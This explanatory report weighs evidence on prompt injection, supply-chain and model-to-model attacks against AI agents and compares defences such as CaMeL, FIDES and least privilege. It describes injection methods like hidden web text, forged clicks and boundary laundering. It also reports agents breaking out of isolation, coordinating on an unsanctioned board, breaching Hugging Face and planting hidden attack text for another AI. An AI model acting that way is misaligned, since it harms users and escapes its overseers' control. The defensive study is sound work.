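Ordinary software packages also remain a danger, because every AI system depends on them. In April 2026, JFrog reported a malicious package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* explains that the package contained a script that npm runs automatically after installation. The script downloaded malware for the victim's operating system from a public Hugging Face repository and uploaded stolen files to private datasets there. Blocking suspicious web addresses would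 have helped little, because a company that works with AI can hardly block Hugging Face.

The attacker had created this package, so a company that installed only packages it already knew would have been safe. That rule does not protect the company when an attacker takes over a package it has used for years, because the attack then arrives in the package's next update.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

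An attacker who controls a model hub can replace a file that people already trust. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which Pradhan and colleagues say supplies more than 2.5 million models to 13 million users. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications it hosts. It also checked the software packages and system images it distributes and found them clean.

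*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later found no unauthorised change to its code and no bulk copying of its databases, and that the machines it examined had not written to a database. The article cautions readers about all these results, because a company can find that no unauthorised package went out and still not know whether the intruders could have sent one.

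That power matters to customers almost as much as its use. If the agents had replaced a popular model, the usual advice to check the publisher's account would have failed, because the wrong file would have appeared under the right account name. A customer who had recorded the file's fingerprint before July could have compared it with the new download's, but someone downloading the model for the first time that weekend would have had nothing to compare. A matching fingerprint also shows only that a file hasn't changed, not that the original was harmless.

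Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the machines involved and advised all its users to replace their access tokens. Anyone with a developer's write-access token can publish new versions of that developer's models, so a thief who stole one could poison the models without breaking into the hub again.

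## How much of this has happened outside the laboratory?

The published cases fall into four grades of evidence. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a system they built themselves. In a live exploit, they attack a product that people use, normally with the researchers' own accounts and data. In an attempt by real attackers, someone outside research puts malicious material where a victim's system could encounter it. In a case of confirmed harm, a victim has lost money, data or control of a machine. Only the last two grades can show whether attackers are doing what the forecasts predicted.

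### Thirty-six cases

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, collected 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They describe it with a kill chain, a term from conventional security for the stages of an intrusion. Theirs has seven:

1. getting the prompt into the model's input
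2. jailbreaking the model
3. finding out what the application can reach
4. persisting, for example in the agent's memory
5. fetching new orders from the attacker
6. spreading to other agents, applications or users
7. achieving the goal, such as stealing data

According to the abstract, at least 21 attacks covered four or more stages. The paper's breakdown by period adds up to 22: none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. The introduction's total of 15 seems to cover only the last period. No attack covered more than five stages.

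This is good evidence that attacks have become more elaborate, but the number of stages is a poor measure of danger. A fraudster who redirects one payment may need only the first and last stages. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, which may favor novel attacks because those get researchers more attention.

Researchers produced almost all the cases. Two of the three worms, Morris II and Prompt Infection, ran only on applications their inventors had written. Most of the other cases are exploits of live products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack AI and Cursor. In the clearest loss, someone got Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000 in November 2024. But Freysa was a public game that invited people to try this, so it is a weak example of theft.

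Only one of the 36 attacks, an October 2023 test on GPT-4V, entered through an image, which contained hidden text. Brodt and colleagues also label ArtPrompt as multimodal, but it draws words with keyboard characters, which reach the model as text. Two other attacks started from add-ons, a malicious tool server and a skill file, so they overlap with supply-chain compromise.

### Four attacks in ten days

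Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security*, an article for The Next Web, that the same flaw underlies all of them. Adversa AI lists the targets as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to other services, agents' memory, and browser extensions.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The security company Manifold found that the assistant never checked whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could forge one with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar. This attack was not a prompt injection in the usual sense. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version and confirmed that the flaw was still there. By default the user has to approve the task first, but anyone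 who has turned on "Act without asking" gets no warning.

Of the three threats, this attack most resembles supply-chain compromise, because the victim must already have installed a bad extension. It needs no image, hidden text or message from another agent. Anthropic could presumably fix it by verifying the click, whereas nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. Connectors and memory normally supply a model with text, so those two attacks would use the oldest channel, text.

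In August the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers already on the market. According to Notebookcheck, an attacker needed only one crafted e-mail to exploit Claude in Chrome once the user asked for a summary of the inbox. The assistant leaked the contents of the mailbox and shared the user's entire Google Drive with the attacker, who also gained control of the user's Slack and X accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Zenity used a calendar invitation to attack Perplexity's Comet browser.

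These are serious live exploits, and both entered through text. They suggest that attackers didn't yet need images to get into a leading product.

### What real attackers have tried

Google looked for real attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion web pages. A program searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Gemini then judged whether each phrase was out of place, and people reviewed the results. A simple search mostly found harmless writing about prompt injection. (Unit 42's article on the subject might have been a hit too, since it opens with a notice telling AI agents not to obey its examples.)

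Most of what remained after filtering was pranks, notes to guide AI summaries, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep crawlers away. A few pages contained crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no page counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The search also left out most social media and all private e-mail, and could miss unusual wording.

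Unit 42 concluded from its own records of live websites that attackers are actively using indirect injection as a weapon. Its data look similar to Google's, although its conclusion sounds much more alarming. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, and 37.8% of the injections were in plain view. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, though one of Unit 42's examples is just a hidden line telling the model that reads it to delete its database.

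In a more elaborate example from December 2025, a scam page advertising military glasses contained 24 injections meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert. One drew its text on a canvas, a web page element that displays pixels, so that a model might read it from the picture. This appears to be a real attempt at multimodal injection, although the attacker was plainly trying every method available. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad reviewer in actual use.

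Some attackers also try to make agents pay them. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text and metadata contained instructions for any agent reading the page to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, with a card or cryptocurrency. The same attacker had ten code repositories linked to similar sites. One of those sites, which offers running shoes, also appears in Unit 42's article, so the two companies' findings partly concern the same attacker.

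Zscaler tested the fake documentation on an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money. Four of the 26 models it tried made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency, and used hidden text to tell models that the copy was authoritative. It fooled none of the 26 models when they had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

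The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the fake licence, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right amount would not have proved that an agent had paid, because the page showed human visitors the same bill.

Zscaler therefore found real attempts but no confirmed loss. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reported this correctly. But OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. A researcher who counted harms from the monitor would include one that Zscaler never reported.

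Criminals are also selling tools for this. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums in July 2026 for programs that hide instructions in e-mails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, so a buyer running the $3 licence scam would need about 50 payments a month to cover the subscription.

All of the tools Proofpoint describes use text. One hides its instruction in the written description attached to an image, which isn't multimodal injection because the instruction isn't in the pixels. Some of the products may not work. In one PDF, the instruction sits where an agent might never read it. An advertisement for a tool is also weaker evidence than an attack that uses it, because it shows only that someone hopes to sell the tool.

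Proofpoint speculates that most criminals have not switched to attacking AI systems because attacking people still works so well. Sceptics similarly argue that attackers will stay with text because it is easier. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which suggests organised tooling. But neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

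### What OWASP counted

For its 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, OWASP compared its experts' votes with a record of incidents for the first time. ReversingLabs says the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the votes make up three quarters of the final weighting and the incidents one quarter.

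Prompt injection came first overall, but would have been outside the top ten on incidents alone. The weighting makes this possible. Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 1 (OWASP's actual scale may differ), so that

score = 0.75 × votes + 0.25 × incidents

A risk with the highest possible vote score and no incidents scores 0.75. A risk with the most incidents scores higher only if its own vote score is above two thirds. Prompt injection's first place therefore shows mainly that experts worry about it.

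Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more power or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth to third. That move alone is enough to explain why supply-chain risk fell from third to fourth and data poisoning also fell one place, so these drops don't mean there were fewer attacks.

OWASP's total of 7,714 "incidents" draws on vulnerability databases, which list reported flaws whether or not an attacker ever used them. The total therefore mixes evidence of very different strength and is not a count of attacks.

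### Why so few recorded injections?

OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible for companies that use the most resistant models and have good security staff. But several capable models with public weights were still easy to fool in late 2026. If attackers were trying hard and only good defences were stopping them, many companies with poor defences should have become victims, and none of these records shows that. OWASP's explanation is also hard to refute from its own data, since a high incident count would have justified ranking injection first too.

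Serious attacks may be rare. Google's search and Proofpoint's account of criminals' incentives both support this, at least for the open web and the period they cover.

Victims may also not recognise attacks. An agent that obeys an injection uses its normal access, so its logs can look like ordinary work. Zscaler's research director told SC Media that the payments of $1 to $5 might be deliberately small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Some attacks may never enter a vulnerability database because the vendor decides they aren't flaws in its product, as ServiceNow and Hugging Face did with attacks that researchers reported to them. Recorded attacks can also end up in another category. If an injection makes an agent leak a customer's data, a classifier might well file the case under disclosure of sensitive information, which came second on the list.

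Two kinds of data would help separate these explanations. Researchers could run decoy agents with weak defences, fake mailboxes and fake wallets, and record every attack on them. Investigators could also review past unexplained errors by real agents and check what each agent had read beforehand. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | Attacks on weak decoys | Injections behind past errors |
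|---|---|---|
| Good defences stop most attacks | Many, often successful | Few |
| Attacks are rare | Few | Few |
| Victims don't recognise attacks | Many, often successful | Many |

The decoys would have to receive e-mail and shared documents as well as browse the web, because attackers may prefer channels that Google can't search. Companies that respond to break-ins already have some of the evidence for the second test. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on such work by its Mandiant unit. AI developers could add the number of injection attempts their filters block, which would show whether few attacks succeed because few are tried or because many are blocked.

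On present evidence, the best explanation for the small number of attacks reported on the open web is that they are rare there. For company mailboxes and documents, there is too little data to tell whether attacks are rare or often go unrecognized.

### How the forecasts have done

The original forecasts gave no dates, so a prediction that hasn't come true by December 2026 could still prove correct. The table shows the strongest evidence for each threat and a verdict on whether attackers have adopted it.

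| Threat | Live exploits by researchers | Attempts by real attackers | Confirmed harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal injection | Yes | One probable case, result unknown | None identified | Undecided |
| Model-to-model exploitation | Yes | AI agents during tests, but no known criminals | Hugging Face break-in, if it counts | Partly borne out |
| Supply-chain compromise | Yes | Many | Likely, but victims not identified | Borne out for files and add-ons, undecided for weights |

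**Multimodal injection.** Trail of Bits used an image to steal calendar data in 2025, which shows that the attack works on real products. The only sign of criminal interest is the canvas text in the advertisement for military glasses. According to Invicti's account of the OWASP list, injection through images, sound and video is increasingly viable and mostly undefended, but that isn't evidence of attacks, and the tools on sale in July 2026 still relied on text.

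**Model-to-model exploitation.** Costello's attack on ServiceNow was a live exploit. The strongest evidence from outside research involves AI agents that nobody had told to attack outsiders. LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026) recounts a case that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August. During a routine security evaluation, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public open-source project. It worked out that an AI assistant helped to run the project, and wrote its attack as text that the assistant could read but people wouldn't see.

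The break-in at Hugging Face caused confirmed harm, since the intruders obtained credentials and internal data. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is model-to-model exploitation if the messages made agents join that would otherwise have stayed out, but only coordination if the agents would have attacked anyway. Either way, the messages were unlike the forged and intercepted ones in OWASP's list for agents.

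**Supply-chain compromise.** Real attackers have published malicious models, skills and packages, although nobody has identified a victim of the Hugging Face models with poisoned chat templates. There is no known case of a criminal using a backdoor in a model's weights.

Attackers seem to have moved into the supply chain without giving up text injection. Google saw malicious text on the web increase as well, and criminals were still paying to develop text injection in the summer of 2026. Poisoned packages were also a familiar crime long before language models, so many of the people publishing malicious models and skills may be committing the same crime with a new kind of file. The success of this forecast therefore doesn't show that better defences on text pushed attackers into the supply chain.

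## How can a system limit the harm when its model is fooled?

The builders of a system can defend it against injection in three ways. They can train the model to rank instructions by source, so that the user's request outweighs a sentence on a web page. They can add a filter that searches the model's input or output for attacks. Or they can accept that some attacks will fool the model and restrict what it can do afterwards. In the invoice example, training and filters are meant to keep the assistant from acting on the faint line about a new bank account, and restrictions are meant to block the payment if those defenses fail.

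### Training and filters against an attacker who adapts

Developers train a model to rank instructions by giving it documents that contain instructions the user never gave, then rewarding answers that ignore them and carry out the user's request. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through only 2% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. When Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks on the same benchmark, 96% succeeded.

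Meta SecAlign was one of the 12 defences they attacked. The table groups them by how they work.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training | StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
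| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which it performed instead of the user's.

The texts that got past the filters often looked harmless. One was a note describing a supposed company policy that required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to block such notes would also block many legitimate ones.

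MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they must have come from the outside text. Attacks written without knowledge of MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the method and told the model to behave normally if it was only summarising.

Combining defences helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a model obeys 2% of injections and a filter misses 10%, only 0.2% should get past both, provided the two fail independently. But an adaptive attacker looks for a text that gets past both at once. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters too. They still recommend filters as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of those researchers have found on the open web.

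Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already beaten eight defences, each more than half the time, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls stopping 95% of attacks "a failing grade" in web security, because attackers will look for the other 5%. The main designs that restrict a fooled model appeared a few months before Nasr and colleagues published, but their paper gave later researchers a reason to concentrate on such designs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite it when explaining why they compare their design only with others that offer guarantees.

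Training has improved since then. Nasr and colleagues noted that in computer vision, adversarial training gave real robustness only when developers generated new attacks during training, and OpenAI takes that approach with GPT-Red. A model that fails once in 500 attempts is much safer than one that fails once in ten, but nobody can predict which attempt will succeed. That matters a great deal if the model can move money.

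### CaMeL, step by step

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern as a workaround in 2023. One model plans and can use tools but never sees outside material. A second, quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind fixed a flaw in the pattern and turned it into a working system called CaMeL.

Suppose the clerk in the invoice example asks the assistant to pay this morning's invoice from a supplier called Harlow Paper. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

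1. The planning model receives only the clerk's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the scanned invoice.
3. The interpreter gives the scan to the quarantined model, which fills in a form with fixed fields.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records.
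5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their records against the company's policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the clerk.

The program might look like this:

```
scan    = get_invoice("Harlow Paper", today)
invoice = read(scan, fields=[amount, account])
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The faint line can't add a step to this program, because the planner finished writing it before anything read the scan. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. The line can still fool the quarantined model into returning the fraudster's account number. The Dual LLM pattern had this same flaw, and would have run the correct tool with the wrong details.

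CaMeL's records deal with this if the company has a suitable rule, such as one requiring the account number in a payment to come from its own supplier register. The number in this program came from an e-mail attachment, so the interpreter stops the payment. The form has no field for the claim that someone has verified the new account, so that claim stays in the scan.

The same rule stops the fraud of printing a wrong account number on an otherwise normal invoice, because that number also has the wrong origin. The amount comes from the scan too and needs its own rule, such as requiring it to match the order. When Harlow Paper changes banks, the interpreter will block legitimate payments until someone updates the register.

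Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI. But he worries that users would have to write and maintain its policies, and he finds such rules hard to think through himself.

### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's published code on all of AgentDojo, in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, while the paper's own system, which lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on, while a rival design that also enforces policies completed about twice as many.

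Other researchers describe a smaller loss in completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from designs of this kind at up to 30% of tasks, and they think the usual comparison is unfair. It counts a protected agent's task as failed if the agent would have needed a person's approval, but lets the undefended agent take any action without asking. Many real products ask for approval before any action with consequences.

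An attack success rate of zero also means little if the agent does hardly any work. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a defence that removes tools the task doesn't seem to need stopped all 576 attacks in AgentDojo's banking tests, but the agent completed only 25% of its tasks, down from 87% without the defence. Less strict designs can keep the agent more useful. *Kairos* (2026), which enforces security at the boundary between an agent and the rest of the system, cut average attack success on GPT-4.1 from 28.3% to 1.3%, while the share of tasks completed when the agent wasn't under attack fell only from 87.0% to 84.6%. These were AgentDojo's attacks, so an attacker who adapted to Kairos might do better.

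CaMeL can't complete some tasks, even with better models, because its planner has to write the whole program before anything reads the data. It can't carry out a request like "do everything on today's to-do list", for example. The program can contain branches, but only ones the planner wrote in advance.

### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES allows more of these tasks by letting the planner choose each step after the last one has finished. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how it labels every piece of data in two ways. An integrity label says whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. If the agent makes a new value z from x and y, then

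label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ means the stricter combination of the two. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the new list contains only people on both old lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla.

The planner's context (everything it has read so far) has a label too. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can open the variable or pass it to another tool unopened. Opening it makes the whole context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks any consequential action the planner proposes, such as a payment. A separate rule allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

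The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice from eight options carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An attacker can make the answer false but can't fit an instruction into it. A company may therefore decide to let the planner see such answers and keep its permission to act.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In their tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded with the policy checks on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

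| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The labels made the ordinary agent safe but nearly useless on Slack tasks. Hiding data in variables restored some of its usefulness. Travel tasks were an exception because most of their tools could already run on untrusted data, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

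Many of the remaining failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an injection tries to make it do. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on outside data in a similar way, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A company could estimate how much work it would lose by counting how many of its own tasks are like this.

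### Simpler designs

Few companies will build an interpreter, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, four of them simpler than the Dual LLM and CaMeL. All six are designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
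|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong item picked, if they can write the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the details of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about their own document |
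| Dual LLM | A planner handles outside data only by name | Change the value behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless policies stop it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step |

In one of their examples, which is close to the invoice system, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and e-mail them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce version, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file forwarded to the accounts department, but could have done the same by writing a real invoice. The attacker can't use the file to make the agent collect other files or send them elsewhere.

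Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. It says that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

An e-mail assistant that reads messages from strangers, has access to private data and can send mail unchecked could be tricked into forwarding its owner's mail to a spammer. Its developer can remove one of these three conditions by letting it read only trusted senders, by giving it no private data, or by having a person check each outgoing message. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a similar list, but its third item is only outside communication, so it fits data theft better than fraudulent payments.

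The invoice system has all three properties, even though it is split into two agents. The assistant reads untrusted scans, and the payments agent has access to the bank and can move money. The payments agent also processes untrusted input, because the account number in the assistant's message came from a scan. Each agent seems to pass the test when checked separately, so the rule works only if the company applies it to data as it moves through the whole system.

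Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions. The rule reduces the worst consequences of an injection, but a fooled agent may still give its user false information.

### Images, voices and screens

These designs work as well on a scanned invoice as on text. The planner never receives the image, so it makes no difference whether the attacker used faint letters or pixels computed from a model's gradients. The quarantined model may misread the account number, but the number still comes from the scan.

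Speech is harder to isolate if the user gives instructions by voice. CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted. In the attacks that Liu and colleagues tested, a hidden voice was in the same recording as the user's, so an attacker could reach the planner directly.

An agent that operates a computer through its screen is the hardest case. It normally looks at a new screenshot before each click, and any screenshot may contain an advertisement or a stranger's post. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes its complete program without seeing the screen. The program repeatedly queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against a prediction (such as "a cookie banner is visible") and takes one of the branches the planner prepared. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with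 five and four on AgentDojo.

The approach reportedly retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 28% of the 109 tasks. Its success depended mostly on the planner, so the performance loss should shrink as planners improve.

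The attacker can't add a step but can influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the program queried the quarantined model for the cookie notice's position, the model returned the position of the fake one, and the click took the agent to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code detected the fake in one type of advertisement but missed it in another. A second model that checked the first one's answers missed an attack made with altered pixels. AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups would pose the same difficulty, because a click can follow the plan and still land on a misleading button.

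*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a more direct attack on the same design. The user asks the agent to vote for a post on a forum. A fake moderator's notice elsewhere on the page tries to make the quarantined model return the position of a different button, so the agent votes against another post. The program doesn't change. CaMeL's policies are little help because they need actions with a clear meaning. A rule can forbid payments to unknown accounts, but a click at a given position could do many different things.

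Another approach is to cover the parts of the screen that strangers can write on. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an earlier system by Nikolić and colleagues that redraws those areas as labelled boxes before the agent sees the page. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a box, but the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. It is safer for the rules to list what the agent may see than what to hide, because a missing rule then hides too much of the page instead of exposing the agent to an attack.

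Kolluri and colleagues hid users' posts in a similar way on test versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model, but none succeeded against the protected agent. The protected agent also completed at least as many tasks, because the injected text no longer distracted it. However, the only tasks were to comment on a post or vote for it, which an agent can do without reading the post. The researchers also knew which parts of each page came from users, which an agent on an unfamiliar website would have to work out.

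### Several agents

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. One agent, the orchestrator, could call a second to search a database and a third to send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applications to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the applicants' details to an outside address.

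The database agent and the orchestrator both kept the planted text in variables, so it never reached either planner. Then the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that e-mailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

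The agents had no security policies in this test, but a rule based on where data came from might not have stopped the attack. The messaging agent received the attacker's address in its user's request, where a legitimate address would also appear. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped the attack.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately, much as a parameterised query does. The receiving planner sees the instruction and the names of the data items, and each item carries a record of its origin. These records show where a message's contents came from, which the signatures that Paul and Nandy tested don't, since they show which agent sent it. In the invoice system, the account number would reach the payments agent still marked as coming from a scan.

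On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% figure probably understates the importance of the gap that ordinary CaMeL leaves, because an attacker who knew how the agents were connected would aim for it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the drop was small with the strongest models.

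### When the planner is compromised

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the planning model can be trusted. A backdoor in its weights or a poisoned chat template breaks that assumption even if no outside text reaches the planner, because the trigger can be an ordinary phrase in the clerk's request.

The record of origins could then help the attacker. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL and treats any constant the planner writes into its program as trusted. That makes sense if the constant comes from the user's request. But a backdoored planner could write the fraudster's account number straight into the program, and a rule that forbids only untrusted account numbers would allow it. A rule that accepts only numbers from the supplier register would still block it.

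CaMeLoT can also catch some bad plans before they run. It translates the planner's program into a model of every path the program could take, then checks that model against rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before a computer is disconnected from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the violation and tries again. The check works the same way whether the planner is mistaken or malicious, but it covers only the rules someone has written.

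To measure how much protection remains once the model is fooled, researchers can skip the injection and put the malicious action directly into the agent's output. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests its controls this way on AgentDojo. The result depends mainly on the software around the model and hardly at all on how easily the model can be fooled.

The software that enforces limits on the agent must be out of the attacker's reach. If a downloaded model file contains code that runs when it loads, and the policy checker is on the same machine, the attacker may be able to switch the checker off. The payments system should therefore enforce its own limits, using credentials the agent doesn't have. Limits on a malicious tool should likewise be enforced outside the tool. Kolluri and colleagues leave poisoned tools out of their threat model, so their guarantees would not cover a currency converter that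 sends the details of each payment to a competitor. Blocking the converter's internet access, except to its source of exchange rates, would prevent it from sending them.

### Least privilege and human approval

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. The principle is much older than language models, and it works regardless of how an attack got in. In the invoice system, the assistant needs to read one mailbox and does not need to send e-mail. The payments agent only needs to pay registered suppliers up to the value of an open order, and the bank could refuse any other payment.

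Companies often control an agent's access with nothing more than a login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, so security teams also have to check on whose behalf the agent is acting. Costello's attack on ServiceNow worked because nobody checked whom the agent was acting for.

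Small mistakes in the rules can stop them from working. One of the defences in *The Same Zero* checked where an agent was sending things by looking at fields with names like "recipient" and "account". The field in AgentDojo's e-mail tool is named "recipients", so the check missed it. The attacks that did get through in that test all changed the user's password.

For actions that no rule can settle, most designs require a person's approval. This works badly if requests for approval come too often. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Meta mentions users who confirm a warning without reading it. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing e-mail when he was jet-lagged.

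Labels can reduce how often a system asks for approval, because it has to ask only when an action would break a rule. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent running on o3-mini needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48 on average. Adding labels and checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Their own system, Prudentia, gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asked.

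Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the user answers one question rather than ten. But the user could then approve all ten tasks with one careless answer, so this method is better suited to a to-do list from a colleague than to an invoice from a stranger.

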